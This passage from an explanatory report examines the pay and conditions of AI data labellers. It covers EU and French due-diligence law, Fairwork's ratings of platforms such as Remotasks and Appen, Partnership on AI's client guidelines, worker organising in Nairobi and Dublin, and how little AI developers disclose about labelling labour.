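| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From July 2029 |
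| Right to sue for damages | Common EU rules | Left to national law |

Google, Meta and Microsoft are large enough to remain covered, as is Teleperformance, the French outsourcing company that bought Majorel in 2023. Smaller AI developers and most labelling companies will probably fall below the new thresholds. A small supplier's conditions could still be scrutinised if it worked for a large client.

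How closely the client must examine labelling work is less certain. Under the narrower law, companies first survey broadly, using reasonably available information, and then examine the areas where abuses are most likely and most severe. A company that also buys minerals and electronics may decide to examine mines and factories before labelling. The published investigations of Sama and Scale AI would make it harder for their clients to overlook labelling entirely, but companies could easily overlook a little-known subcontractor.

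Under this law, Brian could complain to the client or report his concerns to a European supervisory authority without first proving that the client employed him. The authority could order changes and impose a fine, which would go to the state. To get compensation, he would need a national law that lets him sue. France has had one since 2017. It applies to large companies based in France, so it would help him against Teleperformance but not Meta.

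## Voluntary standards, workers' associations and disclosure by AI developers

Few labellers can rely on these laws yet, so many depend on standards that companies choose to follow.

Fairwork, a research project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of ten. It has one set of principles for online platforms, 16 of which Fairwork (2025) rated, and another for outsourcing companies such as Sama, which Fairwork (2025) assessed for a second time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI developers and civil society groups, advises the clients who buy labels. *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* lists the coalition's five guidelines. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports the demands of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi.

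| | Fairwork, platforms | Fairwork, outsourcing companies | Partnership on AI, clients | Data Labelers Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payment for all completed work; then the local minimum wage | The local minimum wage; then a living wage | More than the local living wage | Better pay and benefits |
| Contracts | Clear terms; then freedom to refuse tasks | Contracts as long as the project; then permanent jobs after three years | No separate guideline | An end to harsh secrecy agreements |
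| Safety | Less unpaid work and overwork; then protection from health risks | Safe work and limited hours; then paid leave and health care | No separate guideline | Better mental health services |
| Appeal | Reasons and an appeal for every penalty, including rejected work | Appeals against managers' and automated decisions | Clear and regular communication with workers | Not among its reported demands |
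| Representation | Freedom to organise; then formal dialogue with a workers' body | Freedom to organise; then collective bargaining | No separate guideline | Organises labellers itself |

In the Fairwork columns, "then" introduces the second point for a principle, which a company can get only after the first.

The standards differ most on pay. A platform could get full marks for pay from Fairwork by paying on time and meeting the local minimum wage, which was almost nothing in Venezuela in 2021. A labeller there would earn far more under Partnership on AI's living-wage rule.

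### How labelling platforms score

Fairwork drew on platforms' policies, managers' evidence and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Six of the 16 platforms in the 2025 ratings are well known for labelling or similar small tasks:

| Platform | Pay | Conditions | Contracts | Management | Representation | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Appen | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
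| Remotasks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clickworker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Microworkers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five platforms that scored 7 or 8, including ComeUp and Translated, all sell freelance services or translation. None of the six platforms in the table got the point for paying at least the local minimum wage. Appen showed evidence of a minimum wage policy but could not get that point because it had not earned the first pay point.

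A zero means that the researchers found too little evidence to award a point. It does not prove that the platform breaks every principle, and a platform that does not answer the researchers' questions will tend to score badly even if some of its practices are decent.

A low Fairwork score has no legal consequences, so Fairwork relies on publicity and on buyers. It invites organisations to sign a pledge to support better-rated platforms. One suggested commitment is to use only platforms that score at least 7. None of the six labelling platforms meets that threshold, though an organisation could still hire a translator through a platform in the ranking that does.

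### Whether a rating changes anything

Eight platforms made 56 changes after discussions with Fairwork, compared with 17 in the previous round. Remotasks made 11 of the 56. Scale told the researchers that it had added a base payment for the time spent loading and reading a task, and that it automatically offered people a second project when the first ran out. It also began to explain how workers could challenge an account closure. Prolific began paying for screening tests.

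Scale called the evaluation "overly subjective" and said the score did not reflect all its progress. Remotasks scored only 2 because a platform must meet every condition of a threshold to get the point.

Fairwork estimates that the 56 changes will affect more than two million workers. That figure is the total number of workers registered on the eight platforms, many of whom may do little or no work there. Fairwork also counts changes in policy, which may not be carried out in practice. The Egyptian freelance platform Elharefa went from 1 point to 8 largely by rewriting its terms, and Fairwork acknowledges that it still needs to be checked whether workers benefit. More than half of the 16 platforms had some form of appeal process, but 40 per cent of the workers surveyed did not know of one.

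Sama is the best test of voluntary standards so far because researchers later checked the company again. In 2023, Fairwork first gave Sama 0 points, then raised its score to 5 after it made 24 changes and commitments. When Fairwork completed its follow-up in October 2025, it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24, and it lowered the score to 3.

The lower score does not show that conditions got worse, because Fairwork had also changed how it scored. In 2023 it gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and promises that had produced concrete improvements. Sama had made some improvements. It had stopped using software that monitored workers' screens, and its contracts now lasted as long as the project. But it had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default, and it still left people "on the bench" without pay between contracts.

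During the follow-up, Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by only 2.3 per cent, to 30,805 shillings ($238). It said it based the calculation on the Anker method, a common way of estimating a living wage, but it left out the cost of feeding dependants. Workers also said that correcting tasks and attending compulsory meetings could go unpaid. Sama changed its overtime policy to cover this time, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient evidence for the first pay point. This was generous, because Fairwork had been unable to confirm many of the earlier promises.

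The evidence from workers is limited too. Sama agreed to take part but did not give the researchers access to its offices or approve a survey of its staff. The researchers instead found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and social media, and this method may have favoured people with complaints. Sama's liquidation in 2026 means nobody will find out whether the latest 22 changes and commitments would have lasted.

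Appen was more open, letting researchers visit its office in Imus, in the Philippines, and survey the staff, 129 of whom gave valid answers. Fairwork (2025) gave the office 4 points after Appen made 15 changes, including dropping a monitoring tool called Time Doctor and setting up a monthly forum with elected leaders. Basic pay was about 15 per cent above the regional minimum wage, but 57 per cent of respondents worried about living costs always or most of the time. Appen still put people on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client had no work. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one worker said she had been through months of it.

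The two reports give some support to Scale's complaint about subjectivity. Appen got both points for fair management, although one labeller said he had seen people "let go after they complained". Sama got neither, partly because workers there reported bullying and feared losing their contracts if they raised grievances. The difference in scores may be justified, since Appen's workers generally thought its policies were effective, but it depends on how the scorers weighed conflicting accounts.

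The same pattern appears at Tinkogroup, a labelling company with a remote workforce mainly in Ukraine. Fairwork (2026) recorded 15 changes there, including revised contracts, but earnings remained below estimates of a living wage and workers had no paid leave. Companies seem much more willing to rewrite a policy than to take on a large, permanent cost. Fairwork also advises the companies it scores and offers a certification scheme, so it has some interest in showing that its involvement works.

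Research on client companies provides little evidence about results for workers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It found that guidelines and toolkits had become more common, and that developers were beginning to consult outsiders such as data annotators, though often with difficulty. The review excluded studies that looked only at crowdworkers, and just nine of the 161 included participants from Asia, so it can't show whether a labeller in Manila is better off because a client adopted a guideline. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which buys labelled data.

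### A pay floor set by the client

Partnership on AI's guidelines ask clients to pay labellers more than the local living wage, test projects on a small scale first, choose suitable workers, give them verified instructions and keep in regular contact with them. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind helped develop the guidelines and adopted them throughout the organisation, according to Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers*. DeepMind is the clearest case of a client adopting a minimum pay rate.

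To turn an hourly wage floor into a piece rate, a client needs to run a small trial to time the task. Suppose the living wage is $4 an hour and a task takes 45 seconds, plus an average of 15 seconds for reading instructions and waiting for the next item. A client that counts only the 45 seconds would expect 80 tasks an hour and offer 5 cents each. The labeller would finish 60 and earn $3. To reach $4, the client has to pay about 6.7 cents per task. Even at that rate, a slower worker or one whose work the client rejects would earn less than the floor.

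Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) is meant to prevent this mistake. It includes questions for development teams about whether they have counted time spent on training, reading instructions, and finding and reviewing work, and whether workers are paid for everything they complete. Partnership on AI's *Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) has questions for suppliers, such as how often they withhold or delay wages and why.

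These are good questions, but the client's own staff fill in the template, and Partnership on AI can't fine anyone for a bad answer. The draft guidance for suppliers did not specify what a good answer would be. Partnership on AI explained in its 2024 *Public Comment* form that business models vary and that it did not want to set "an arbitrary ceiling". Setting a minimum would have avoided that problem, since companies could still have exceeded it.

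DeepMind's adoption of the guidelines does not show that anyone's pay rose. The effect depends largely on whether the pay floor applies to a supplier's subcontractors. It is unclear, for example, whether DeepMind's policy covered the lower-paid raters who worked on Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic's staffing agencies.

### The pressure on suppliers

Suppliers have limited room to improve conditions if their clients can easily replace them. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 analysis for SOMO, identified at least 30 companies that supply labelling and similar work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. By contrast, a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue.

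This risk became clear in 2024, when Google ended a contract that brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to other suppliers. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 employees. Nobody knows how many freelancers lost work. American workers on the project had won a raise a year earlier. The timing does not prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but another supplier could easily conclude that it did.

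Workers can also suffer from disputes between clients. After Meta agreed to buy a stake in Scale AI in 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly because it did not want Meta to learn about Google's plans. Google had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to what Scale's freelancers earn.

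Silva relied on public sources, which document suppliers' dependence on clients and clients' sudden departures better than they document contract terms. Contracts between clients and suppliers are rarely public, and it is unusual that the rate OpenAI paid Sama, $12.50 an hour, is known. Telus names pressure on prices as a business risk when clients consolidate, which is some direct evidence of that pressure. This supports Silva's general argument but does not show that every client imposes unfair terms.

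Large technology companies could use the same power to raise standards. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends labelling companies to customers after checking their cybersecurity and whether staff sign secrecy agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon also checks pay or working conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards require all suppliers to provide safe workplaces and treat workers with dignity. If they do, asking for proof of wages during the existing checks would not add much work.

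### The Data Labelers Association and the strike at Covalen

Kenyan labellers set up the Data Labelers Association to campaign for fair pay, better conditions and mental health support, according to *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025). Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual conversations with strangers. Asia told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder before he stopped.

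In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. It has also campaigned against the bill that would shield clients from claims, and considered suing over unpaid work on Remotasks. But it has no power to inspect employers. As of October 2025, Sama, then one of the city's best-known labelling companies, had not recognised any independent workers' body, though its policy allowed staff to join one.

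Labellers who work at home may never meet a colleague. Alejandra, an Appen worker in Peru interviewed by Fairwork, lost her account in 2024 and waited months for an explanation. She discovered only through a closed Facebook group that people in countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Nigeria had similar problems. Some labellers don't know which company to complain about. Du and Okolo cite an investigation in which Kenyans working on Remotasks did not know that Scale owned it.

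People who work in offices can find each other more easily, but their managers can also find them more easily. A Sama worker told Fairwork that when staff raised problems, managers reminded them that many others wanted the job. A company that uses short contracts can let an organiser's contract run out instead of dismissing them. In Turkey, moderators alleged that a TikTok contractor fired them for trying to form a union. Secrecy agreements add to the risk, since labellers may not know how much they can tell a union official about their work.

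Some forms of organising suit scattered workers better than a traditional union. Turkopticon, a browser plug-in, lets people on Mechanical Turk rate clients and warn each other about those who reject work unfairly. This can help workers avoid bad clients, but it doesn't let them negotiate a minimum price. Clients can also easily move work from one country to another, a problem that the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators tries to address.

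A strike is more practical where people share an employer and a workplace. In January 2026, workers at Covalen's Dublin offices, who provide Meta with services that include AI training, went on strike. Silva reports that they demanded union recognition, higher pay and better terms for leave and redundancy. It is unclear whether Covalen accepted any of these demands. Labellers paid by the task in several countries would find it much harder to strike together, because the platform can offer their tasks to others.

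### What developers publish about labour

If AI developers don't say who labels their data, buyers can't favour good employers and unions can't find the responsible client. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Only 15 of them (8.06 per cent) mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation. The researchers also found almost nothing on the subject in 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders.

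They scored each report on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no information, 1 a vague mention and 3 a detailed account. Among the 16 developers in the main comparison, Google and Cohere had the highest average score for labour, at 0.67. OpenAI averaged 0.24, and 11 developers, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, scored zero. The most recent reports, for the 33 models released between April and September 2025, contained no information about labour.

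Outsiders can't fill this gap as they can for other subjects. A university can test a released model for bias without the developer's help, but it can't work out from the model how many people labelled the data or what they earned.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. The interviewees said that labour gets little attention, that it is hard to measure and that assessing it means relying on what developers themselves disclose. One, speaking about social evaluations in general, said companies often run them only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but the regulatory one fits the figures well.

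Difficulty of measurement is a weaker excuse for not disclosing labour conditions than for not disclosing bias, because businesses routinely record hours and payments, while experts disagree about what to measure for bias. A developer may not have its subcontractors' records, but it can require access to them in the contract.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the use of the finished model. The overall score is a poor guide to labour because a developer can do well on the other indicators and still disclose nothing about its labellers. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used.

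A useful disclosure would let a reader compare developers and check whether the figures are plausible. It would include:

- the suppliers and labelling platforms used, with their subcontractors
- the number of workers in each country, the tasks they did and whether they were employees
- median effective hourly pay in each country and the pay of the lowest tenth, next to a living wage and the method used to calculate it
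- the share of work rejected, and how often payments were late
- the number of suspended accounts, appeals and successful appeals
- how many people saw harmful material, for how long, and what care they could get
- whether workers could join a union and discuss their conditions despite secrecy agreements
- who checked the figures, and whether they spoke to workers without managers present

Companies can reasonably object to part of this list, because the names of suppliers and the kinds of specialists they hire can reveal what a developer plans to build. Google's break with Scale suggests that companies take this risk seriously. A developer could delay publishing the names until after the model's release, or give them to an independent auditor. But the risk doesn't justify hiding what a labeller in Kenya earned per hour, because a competitor could learn very little about the next model from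 that figure.
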